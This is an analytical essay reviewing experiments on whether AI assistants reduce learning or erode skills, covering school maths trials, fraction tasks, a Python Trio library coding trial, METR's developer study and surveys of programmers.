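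In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem, some of them with an AI assistant, and then asked everyone questions about it without AI. The whole experiment took about 20 minutes. Among participants with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the follow-up questions than those who hadn't, while those with more education scored about the same either way. Among the assistant's users, scores were substantially higher only for people who had both relied heavily on it and kept working hard at the task themselves. Participants chose how much effort to make, so the more motivated ones might have done better anyway. The questions were also about the case they had just worked on, so a good score may reflect remembering that case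 more than being able to solve another.

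## Experiments that take the assistant away after a short use

The consultants and the Argentine adults worked with an assistant for a few hours at most before researchers took it away. Other researchers have run the same kind of experiment on schoolchildren, undergraduates and paid online volunteers, randomly assigning people to practise with or without an AI assistant and then testing everyone without it. As with the consultants, random assignment makes the control group's score a good estimate of SN, the score without the tool.

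The most striking result in these experiments is usually the drop in the AI group's score when the assistant is removed, but that drop is little evidence of skill loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) calls it the tool-removal cost and points out that, despite the name, it measures what the tool adds at that moment. The gap between the two groups on the final test is more informative because it measures the shortfall. Splitting that shortfall into erosion and forgone growth still requires a baseline.

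### Material that students are still learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely cited experiment at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed an earlier topic and the pupils worked through practice problems. They then sat a closed-book exam with questions that each closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

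Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT-4, either as an open chatbot much like ChatGPT or as a guided tutor. The guided tutor had the solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not the answer. The table shows average scores out of 100, based on results from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

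| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the open chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group. The difference is about five marks out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and looks larger as a percentage because scores were low in every group. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.020 from a reanalysis using a stricter test than the original, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Pupils who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the control group, so their higher practice scores did not mean that they had learned more.

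When Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors do not seem to have taught pupils bad methods. Pupils did much worse in practice on problems where the chatbot tended to make logical errors, but those errors had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch and missed the practice. If that is right, a more accurate chatbot would not have prevented the harm.

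This shortfall most likely reflects learning the pupils missed rather than skill they lost. The control group averaged only 32 out of 100 in the exam, so few of these pupils had mastered the topics, and the practice period was their chance to improve. A trial with programmers learning an unfamiliar library found a similar shortfall. The Turkish pupils who had used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. This supports the argument of Macnamara and colleagues that learners can mistake the ease of assisted work for understanding.

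People sometimes learn more when they are allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without AI.

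The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The Turkish pupils had to learn to carry out a method, and they could skip the exercise by copying the chatbot's solution. The undergraduates had to understand and remember facts. More than half of those with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain concepts, and they still had to understand the explanations. The students with access also reported spending a little less of their time on writing and a little more on reading and searching.

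### Skills that people learned years before

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, for which the researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online. The first tested fractions, a skill most adults had already learned at school. The AI group solved 12 problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the result by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The control group did all 15 problems alone. Participants in both groups could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on results.

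The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows the results on the final three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
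| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in problems solved in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where weak participants could pass using the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, they used a short pretest to decide whom to exclude, and gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the assistant did. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

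Forgetting cannot explain even a six-point gap. Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day of training, and 15 minutes is too short a time to forget a skill people have had since school. The cause must be something that can change within minutes, such as how hard people try, how soon they give up, how much help they expect or how warmed up they are.

Liu and colleagues favour reduced persistence as the explanation. They suggest that when an assistant finishes each task in seconds, working alone starts to feel slower and harder. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They tested neither idea. They treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, but people are more likely to skip a problem if they can't see how to start it. Skipping also accounts for at most about half of the gap in each experiment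 (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). The rest came from wrong answers, although some of the people who gave them may have been trying less hard.

A lack of warm-up could also explain much of the gap. Just before the test, the control group in the fraction experiments had done 11 or 12 problems by hand and had seen the correct solution each time they made a mistake. That would be a useful refresher for an adult who last divided fractions at school. Many people in the AI group had copied answers and took the test without that practice. In that case, the assistant would have reduced their practice without making them any less persistent.

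A third group that spent the practice period on something unrelated would help separate these explanations. If people who had used the assistant did worse than people who had spent the same 15 minutes on a crossword, missed practice could not fully explain the difference. Trattner includes such a group in his proposed protocol, but none of the experiments described here had one.

### A smaller gap, and none

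In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues ran another experiment with fractions, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), in which 704 British adults practised on ten problems and then solved six alone. People who had practised without AI solved 65 per cent of the test problems, and those who had used an ordinary assistant solved 62 per cent. These two groups had only 283 people between them, so the difference could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true difference anywhere from 11 points worse with the assistant to 5 points better, which is consistent with the six-point gap in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues.

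The design may also have reduced the harm. The assistant gave guidance on how to approach a problem and provided the complete answer only when asked, and Maier and colleagues think this small extra effort made the difference. Fewer than 40 per cent of people with the ordinary assistant ever asked for the complete answer, whereas 61 per cent of the AI group in Liu's second experiment said they had used AI mainly to get answers. Maier and colleagues had also warned participants that the test would be without AI, which gave them a reason to keep practising, while Liu's participants had no such warning.

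The other three groups in the British experiment also had the assistant, but with changes meant to stop people from handing over the work. One group got a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. Another earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and the third got both changes. The notes roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, though both results only narrowly passed a lenient statistical test. People who received the notes still did only about as well as people who had practised without AI (67 per cent with notes alone and 64 per cent with both changes, against 65).

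People who earned points in this way but received no notes used the assistant on fewer problems, yet solved only 58 per cent of the test problems, the lowest average of the five groups. Discouraging people from using AI may therefore not be enough to make their practice more useful.

Cruces and colleagues found no harm after they took the AI away in their Argentine experiment, and a modest gain for less educated participants. Like the fraction experiments, their business task relied on abilities that adults already had, such as reading, reasoning and writing. But they paid participants up to about $18 based on performance, including on the questions answered without AI. The money gave participants less reason to give up, which may be why they showed no drop and Liu's participants did. The researchers also estimate that about 13 per cent of the control group used outside AI tools against the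 rules, which would have hidden part of any difference.

The Turkish pupils did worse in an exam that counted towards their grades, so low stakes can't explain the result. This is another reason to think they had failed to learn the method, whereas Liu's participants knew a method but used it less well for a few minutes.

### Measuring skill before the assistant arrives

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested everyone before practice began, whereas Bastani's experiment had no prior test of each topic and Maier's had no prior test of fractions. The 124 participants, all American graduates, solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order according to five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes with or without help, and then worked alone again. The "AI" was a simulated assistant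 that revealed the correct position of one object per request. Participants lost a fraction of a point for each request, and points were worth money.

In the final phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and those who had not asked placed 3.86. This is weak evidence that help caused harm, because participants chose whether to ask, and those who asked may have found the puzzles harder from the start. Those who did not ask also included the 42 people in the control group, who had no assistant.

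The researchers also randomly assigned the price of help, which allows a better comparison. The three groups started at about the same level. Between the first and last phases, people with no assistant improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. In the terms used earlier, the group with cheap help had an erosion of −1.32, forgone growth of 1.95 and a shortfall of 0.63, about a third of the improvement that practice alone would have brought.

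No group became worse on average at these puzzles, which were new to the participants. People with cheap help were as accurate as the others but slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had no assistant. The difference in improvement is suggestive at best, since it is significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test.

### People who ask for answers

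In several of these experiments, people who asked the assistant for answers later did worse than people who asked for hints or explanations. In Liu's second experiment, those who said they mainly wanted answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who wanted hints or clarification. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults played the endings of Connect Four and Othello games with an AI coach and then without it. People who explained their thinking to the coach tended to play better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22).

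We can't conclude that asking for answers damages skill, because people who ask for answers differ from other users to begin with. In Liu's data, the 37 people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89 per cent of the test problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. An unused assistant can't have made them better at fractions, so they were presumably better from the start, even though the short pretest found no significant difference between the groups. The people who asked for answers may similarly have been worse from the start. In the British experiment, people who were less confident of doing the task without AI also asked for complete answers more often.

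The undergraduate experiment has a similar problem. Contractor and Reyes report that the benefit faded for students who had ChatGPT do the writing for them, but only 9 per cent of the AI users, or roughly seven people, did so.

The randomised comparisons are more reliable because the researchers, not the participants, decided what kind of help people got. Pupils with the guided tutor did better in the exam than pupils with the open chatbot, and the notes in the British experiment improved test scores among people who had the assistant. How people use an assistant therefore seems to affect what they learn, but in both experiments people given the better version did no better than those who had practised without AI.

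### Later tests and longer use

Most of these tests came within minutes of the practice, so it is hard to know how long the effects last. A drop in persistence might disappear overnight, but a pupil who never learned a method would still not know it. A delayed test could distinguish the two, but very few experiments include one. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and the AI group's advantage shrank from 7.2 points to 3.9. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports an experiment on mathematics practice that also used a delayed test. The most encouraging results came when AI help was part of a routine built around getting three answers in a row right, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on the material that students had practised.

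Experiments this short also can't show whether the effects build up. Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose, their closed-book exam scores fell, and in the longer term they did worse on entrance exams. The study is much closer to daily use than a short experiment, but the researchers didn't randomly assign pupils to use AI, so the result depends on how well they accounted for other differences between pupils who started earlier and later.

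Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish experiment, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that "much more work is needed" on long-term learning and skill development. The article also notes that the experiment covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still new. Pupils who have since used chatbots for years may have learned to use them better or come to rely on them more.

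Hardly any of the participants were professionals doing their own work. Contractor and Reyes cite one exception, a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues of patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. The senior lawyers' unaided work was better afterwards, but the junior lawyers' was not. If short use eroded expertise, the senior lawyers should have got worse, since they had the most expertise to lose.

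## Programmers learning an unfamiliar library with AI help

Programmers often have to learn a new library (a package of ready-made code for one kind of job) in the middle of a project. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less about the library when an AI assistant helps with the work. Most participants were professional or freelance programmers, so the trial is closer to working life than the experiments with pupils and online volunteers. Shen did the research on a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and Tamkin works there.

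### Two tasks and a quiz

The library was Trio, which is for writing asynchronous code in the programming language Python. Programs spend much of their time waiting, for example for a server to send back a customer's record. Ordinary code does nothing until the record arrives, while asynchronous code does other work in the meantime, so a program that needs a hundred records can request them all at once. In Python, the word `await` marks each point where the program may pause one job and continue with another. It is easy to leave out, as in this invented timer, which should print a number every second:

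```python
async def timer():
    for number in [1, 2, 3]:
        print(number)
        trio.sleep(1)
```

A debugging question might show a timer that calls `trio.sleep(1)` without `await` and ask why it prints all three numbers at once. The call only sets up the pause and never runs it, and Python warns that it "was never awaited". The last line should be `await trio.sleep(1)`.

The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio. Shen and Tamkin recruited them through a crowd-work platform, paid each $150 regardless of results, and randomly assigned 26 to each group. Twenty-nine participants had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic described the group as mostly junior in its summary of the trial.

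After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Both groups had starter code and a brief introduction to Trio, and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which could see their code and write the full solution to either task. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and said a quiz would follow.

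The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and nobody could use AI to answer them. It covered seven Trio concepts and tested understanding, code reading and debugging. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because programmers can easily look up syntax.

### Results

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
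| Finished the second task in time | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met while coding (median) | 1 | 3 |

The effect size for the quiz was d = 0.738 (p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the assistant did worse than about 77 per cent of those without it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true gap between 4 and 27 percentage points, a wide range because the study had so few people.

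The groups were also slightly unequal by chance. Before the trial, six people in the control group and three in the AI group got full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming. But the AI group was faster in the warm-up, and adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the effect (d = 0.725).

Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, and in the headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* it became a 17% cut in "skill mastery". The 17 is the difference in percentage points between the control group's 67% and the AI group's 50%, so on those scores the AI group did about a quarter worse. But the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of 27 points, which is 15.4 percentage points. Anthropic's description of its chart puts the control group at about 65%, which fits the smaller gap, so the difference was probably nearer 15 points than 17.

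The AI group did not finish significantly faster than the control group (p = 0.391). The 35-minute limit may hide part of the time saved, because the four people in the control group who ran out of time would have needed longer. Some people in the AI group also spent up to 11 minutes in total talking to the assistant, and up to six on a single question.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned to debug by making mistakes and fixing them. Only two of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error were in the control group, and the control group ran into far more errors specific to Trio, such as a missing `await`. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to break down scores by question type, and the trial did not deliberately vary how many errors people met. Scientific American's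 *AI was supposed to save coders time* presented the debugging result as a warning about junior developers, but the control group scored higher on average at every level of experience.

Some of the AI users noticed that they had learned less. One wrote that the assistant had made them "lazy" and that they had not read the introduction to Trio closely. Another wrote that there were "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding. The control group also rated its learning higher, whereas the Turkish pupils who used the open chatbot had noticed no difference. But the programmers gave these ratings and comments after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know.

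### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns based on what they asked the assistant to do.

| Pattern | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
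| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Participants chose their own pattern of using the assistant, so this table is not reliable advice on how to use one. The earlier comparisons between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints have the same weakness. Someone who was struggling had more reason to keep pasting error messages into the chat, and would probably have done badly on the quiz without an assistant. The groups are also very small, and the 86 per cent is the average of two people.

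The paper's abstract describes the three better patterns as ones that "preserve learning outcomes". The 12 people who used them averaged about 69 per cent, close to the control group's 67. But this compares the better half of the AI group with the whole control group, whose better half must also have averaged above 67.

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect of the assistant as causal and the contrast between patterns as descriptive. InfoQ nevertheless reported that the way developers used AI "determined outcomes" more than whether they used it. In support, it cited a ten-week study of 32 Slovenian undergraduates, in which those who used chatbots more for writing and debugging code got lower grades, while those who used them more for explanations did not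 get significantly lower grades. That result is also a correlation, and weaker students may need more code written for them.

Testing the patterns properly would require randomly assigning people to them, as the Turkish school experiment did with the open chatbot and the guided tutor. That experiment's result makes it plausible that asking for explanations would help programmers too, although the size of the benefit is unknown. Slowing down may not be enough on its own, since the nine people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as the nine who pasted it.

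### A skill nobody had yet

None of the participants had used Trio before, so the AI group's entire shortfall was skill they did not gain, rather than skill they lost. They presumably learned something about Trio from the tasks, but less than they would have without AI.

Of the 52 participants, 38 had used asyncio, Python's built-in library for asynchronous code, which uses `await` in the same way. Some would have got a few quiz questions right before they began. But half an hour with a chatbot could not have made them forget what they knew about asyncio, and the control group scored higher because it learned more in that half hour.

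Several reports still describe the result as a loss of skill. ITPro's *‘Not a shortcut to competence’* opens by saying that AI tools may result in many developers "losing key skills in the long-term". InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought programmers were "eroding competency", but also quotes another writer's objection that the trial was only about learning new things. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Agents That Teach*, a paper from the consulting firm Accenture, where they cite the trial as evidence that core abilities such as debugging are eroding.

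The trial could not show whether experienced programmers lose old skills. The participants arrived with years of practice at debugging ordinary Python, but the quiz measured only whether they could debug Trio. The paper's discussion section nevertheless refers to "the erosion of conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging skills", which can be read as a loss of skills the participants already had.

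### Secret AI use in the control group

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before the main trial, and the first two failed because people in the no-AI group used AI. In the first, with 39 participants, about 35 per cent of the no-AI group used it, typically by copying the instructions into a chatbot and pasting back the answer. The researchers found this in the coding platform's copy-and-paste records, and some participants admitted it. They gave stricter warnings in the second pilot, with 107 participants, but around 25 per cent of the no-AI group still used AI, for the quiz as well as the coding.

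The platform that supplied these participants did not allow screen recording, so Shen and Tamkin moved to one that did. The recordings showed no AI use in the control group or during the quiz.

Secret AI use by the control group during practice makes the two groups more alike. If a share q of the control group practises with AI and then takes the quiz honestly, the experiment will measure only (1 − q) times the real gap. A real gap of 15 points would appear as about 11 if a quarter of the control group used AI and about 10 if 35 per cent did. Cheating in the quiz could widen or narrow the measured gap, depending on which group cheated more. The same problem affects any study in which people work unsupervised, including the Argentine experiment.

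The other two pilots, with 20 people each, exposed smaller problems. In one, participants worked out answers by scrolling between quiz questions, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. In the other, the control group lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60 per cent finished both tasks, compared with 90 per cent of the AI group. The control group still did far better on the quiz (d = 1.7). Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main trial, where the quiz gap was less than half that size. They had expected it to shrink, since small pilots tend to exaggerate effects.

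### Tests two days later, and longer courses

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasts. It might close once a programmer has used Trio for a week, or widen if the AI group keeps asking the assistant. To test recall after a delay, Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science undergraduates in Sydney three short tasks in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten questions from memory, and the same ten again two days later.

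| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

The gap in recall barely changed over the two days. This suggests that the students who used ChatGPT had learned less to begin with, since tiredness or low motivation on the day would have worn off. But some questions were about details of the code students had submitted, and anyone who had not written the code had less to remember. A student could forget those details and still be just as good at C.

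The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16 minutes against 24. Contractor and Reyes, who found that American undergraduates learned more with AI, point out that such experiments mix two effects, because people may spend less time learning or learn less per minute. In their own experiment, they gave both groups the same amount of time. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two groups worked for almost equally long, so time on the tasks can't explain much of the gap in learning between them.

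Evidence from whole programming courses is more reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of 1,069 school and university students, all published before the Trio trial. When students took the final test without AI, those who had learned with it did about as well as the others (effect −0.06, confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). This interval excludes an average harm as large as the one in the Trio trial. When they could use AI in the test, they did much better (effect 0.76).

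Students on a course may have come to less harm because they have weeks to catch up and an exam to prepare for. Some students in the control groups may also have used AI, which would pull the measured effect towards zero. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and the researchers often did not control how much AI students used. If a quarter of paid participants use AI after a strict warning, some students told to do their homework without it probably do too.

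### From chatbots to agents

GPT-4o is an old model, and many programmers now use agents, which edit files directly. Users of the chatbot in the Trio trial had to phrase a question, read the answer and move the code across. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when an agent does all this for them. One reason, according to Mehra and colleagues, is that developers searching for the cause of an error would read several explanations and pick up related ideas, whereas an agent gives them a working fix in seconds. Mehra's team has built a prototype that questions developers about the agent's changes, but has not yet tested whether it helps them learn.

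For the experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a restricted chatbot instead of no AI partly because they thought a ban would be hard to enforce.

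The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked (d above 0.80). Most of them copied the task's requirements into their prompts. The seven who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for the six who accepted changes without reviewing them. Those seven also knew more about web programming beforehand, but still scored below the chatbot group's average.

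Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot. Students who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. An employer looking only at the finished features would not have noticed any harm from using the agent.

The experiment tested how well these students understood one program, which is different from skill at web programming. Someone can know a language well without knowing what is in a file an agent has just written. The experiment supports the claim that agents leave people with less understanding of their own code, but it doesn't directly show that people learn fewer transferable skills.

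### Whether knowing the library still matters

One student in the chatbot group asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI can build it. The objection is reasonable for the Trio trial. A current agent would spot a missing `await` in seconds, and a programmer who needs Trio twice a year may be right to leave the Trio code to the agent.

The better argument for learning a library is that programmers who don't know it may not think to ask for what they need. For example, when one of several functions running together in Trio fails and nothing handles the error, Trio cancels the others. A program requesting a hundred records could therefore abandon all the requests still in progress because one record is missing. Someone who doesn't know this may not ask the agent to prevent it, or may test the program only with records that exist. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz's content with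 the supervision of AI-written code in mind, and included questions about this kind of behaviour. They did not test whether people with low scores were worse at supervising an agent.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer to testing supervision by planting bugs in code. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, university staff and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with a chatbot, without knowing that they would later have to search the code for bugs. They found 88.5 per cent of the bugs in code they had written alone, 80 per cent in code they had written with the chatbot and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. Each person searched all three kinds of code, so differences in ability between groups can't explain the result.

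Much of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59 per cent of the bugs they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent in the chatbot code. This memory fades within weeks, and programmers often fix code that they or someone else wrote long ago. They then depend more on general knowledge of the language and its libraries, which the Trio quiz tested but this experiment did not.

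## Experienced programmers who rely on AI assistants

Many experienced programmers now type very little code. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. Montoro (2026), who reported the figure in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, noted that the company doesn't define a contribution. Anthropic repeated the figure in an amended filing in November and also said that the daily volume of code per engineer between July and September was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

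Claude's 90 per cent share of the code doesn't show how much practice each engineer still gets. If a contribution meant volume of code and the share were exactly 90 per cent, the average engineer would now be typing 4.5 times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. That is very unlikely, so either Claude's share is well above 90 per cent or the company counts contributions some other way.

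In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months, not even small edits. He had submitted 22 pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes, in one day. The news site The Decoder quotes another Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months. Employees of the tool's maker have probably gone further in this than most programmers, but their accounts show that a skilled programmer can stop practising entirely and still produce software.

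### Developers who turn down work without AI

The best evidence that experienced programmers depend on AI comes from an experiment that partly failed because of that dependence. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began paying open-source developers, who work on programs with publicly available code, to do tasks in their own projects so it could measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The developers listed each task in advance, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. By February 2026, METR had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most of them had learned to program long before AI assistants existed.

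The design requires developers to accept that they may have to do about half of their listed tasks without AI, and a growing share refused. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI for it, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that it was missing the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI, and that its results were an unreliable guide to how much AI currently speeds up work.

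Refusing to work without AI is a form of dependence, but it does not show a loss of skill. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. A developer who had lost no skill would have the same reason to avoid them. Measuring any loss would require knowing how long such a task took him before he used AI. If it took him 14 hours then instead of 20, he has lost a good deal of speed.

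Another developer compared programming the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison suggests that the developer could still program without AI, though perhaps less well. The same developer said "my head's going to explode" if too much of the work had to be done that way, which could mean impatience or that the work had become harder.

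METR also cut pay from $150 an hour in an earlier 2025 trial to $50 in the new one. A developer who values her time at $100 an hour would end up $1,000 better off after twenty hours of work by hand at the old rate, and $1,000 worse off at the new one. She would accept the task in the first study and refuse it in the second, even if her skill had not changed. METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but that the lower rate probably contributed.

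### What programmers report about their skills

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. Some of them worried that their skills were fading as they delegated more, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025).

Their examples are mostly about missed learning rather than lost skills. One engineer said that debugging a hard problem yourself builds a picture of how the whole system works, and that this happens less when Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI, and so lacks that expertise. A third worried about no longer learning a task by solving an easy case before a harder one.

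A few described losing skills. One engineer reported "for sure atrophying" but thought the skills would come back if needed. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Others were unconcerned or thought they were learning faster because they could try out more ideas. One rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will someday go back to how it was.

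The main concern in the report is a "paradox of supervision". Engineers need coding skills to check what Claude produces, but they may lose those skills by handing over the coding. A security engineer gave the example of a clever but dangerous solution that Claude had proposed, where it took experience to recognise the danger. Bainbridge made nearly the same argument about plant operators in 1983.

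The argument assumes that a person must be able to write code to spot what is wrong with it, and that checking code gives too little practice to maintain that ability. The interviews can't test either assumption. More than half of the staff said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so in 2025 most of them were still closely involved in the code. If careful review is good practice, the supervision that requires skill would also help maintain it, but skimming the output would provide neither good supervision nor good practice. Some staff at Anthropic were already taking precautions, including one who occasionally did a task by hand, knowing that Claude could do it, to stay sharp.

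The sample was not random. About half of the respondents answered posts on internal message channels, and the rest came from 207 people the researchers contacted, 31 per cent of whom replied. People with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The answers were not anonymous, and the researchers thought staff might exaggerate the benefits of their employer's product. An admission of fading skill is therefore somewhat more believable than praise for the tool, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues would say the same.

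A newer survey asked about activities instead of skills. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) analysed answers from 48 people, 33 of them software engineers and the rest students, researchers or teachers. Each person rated 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

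| Activity or experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| Stepping through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Breaking a large problem into parts before writing code | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| Losing track of what a piece of code should do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| Writing large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |

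The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. If disuse erodes skill, the first three rows suggest looking for a loss in how programmers search for information, trace a fault line by line and plan a solution. But less practice may not matter for every skill. Someone who asks an AI what a function does may need the documentation less, and Mali and colleagues say they don't know whether breaking problems down is an important skill for directing AI.

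The last row is odd because people who hand their coding to an assistant should be writing fewer large blocks of code from scratch, yet they rated this statement slightly higher with AI. Some were probably counting code the AI wrote at their request. If so, they may also have counted bugs the AI fixed, in which case the steady rating for finding and fixing bugs would not mean that they practiced this as much as before.

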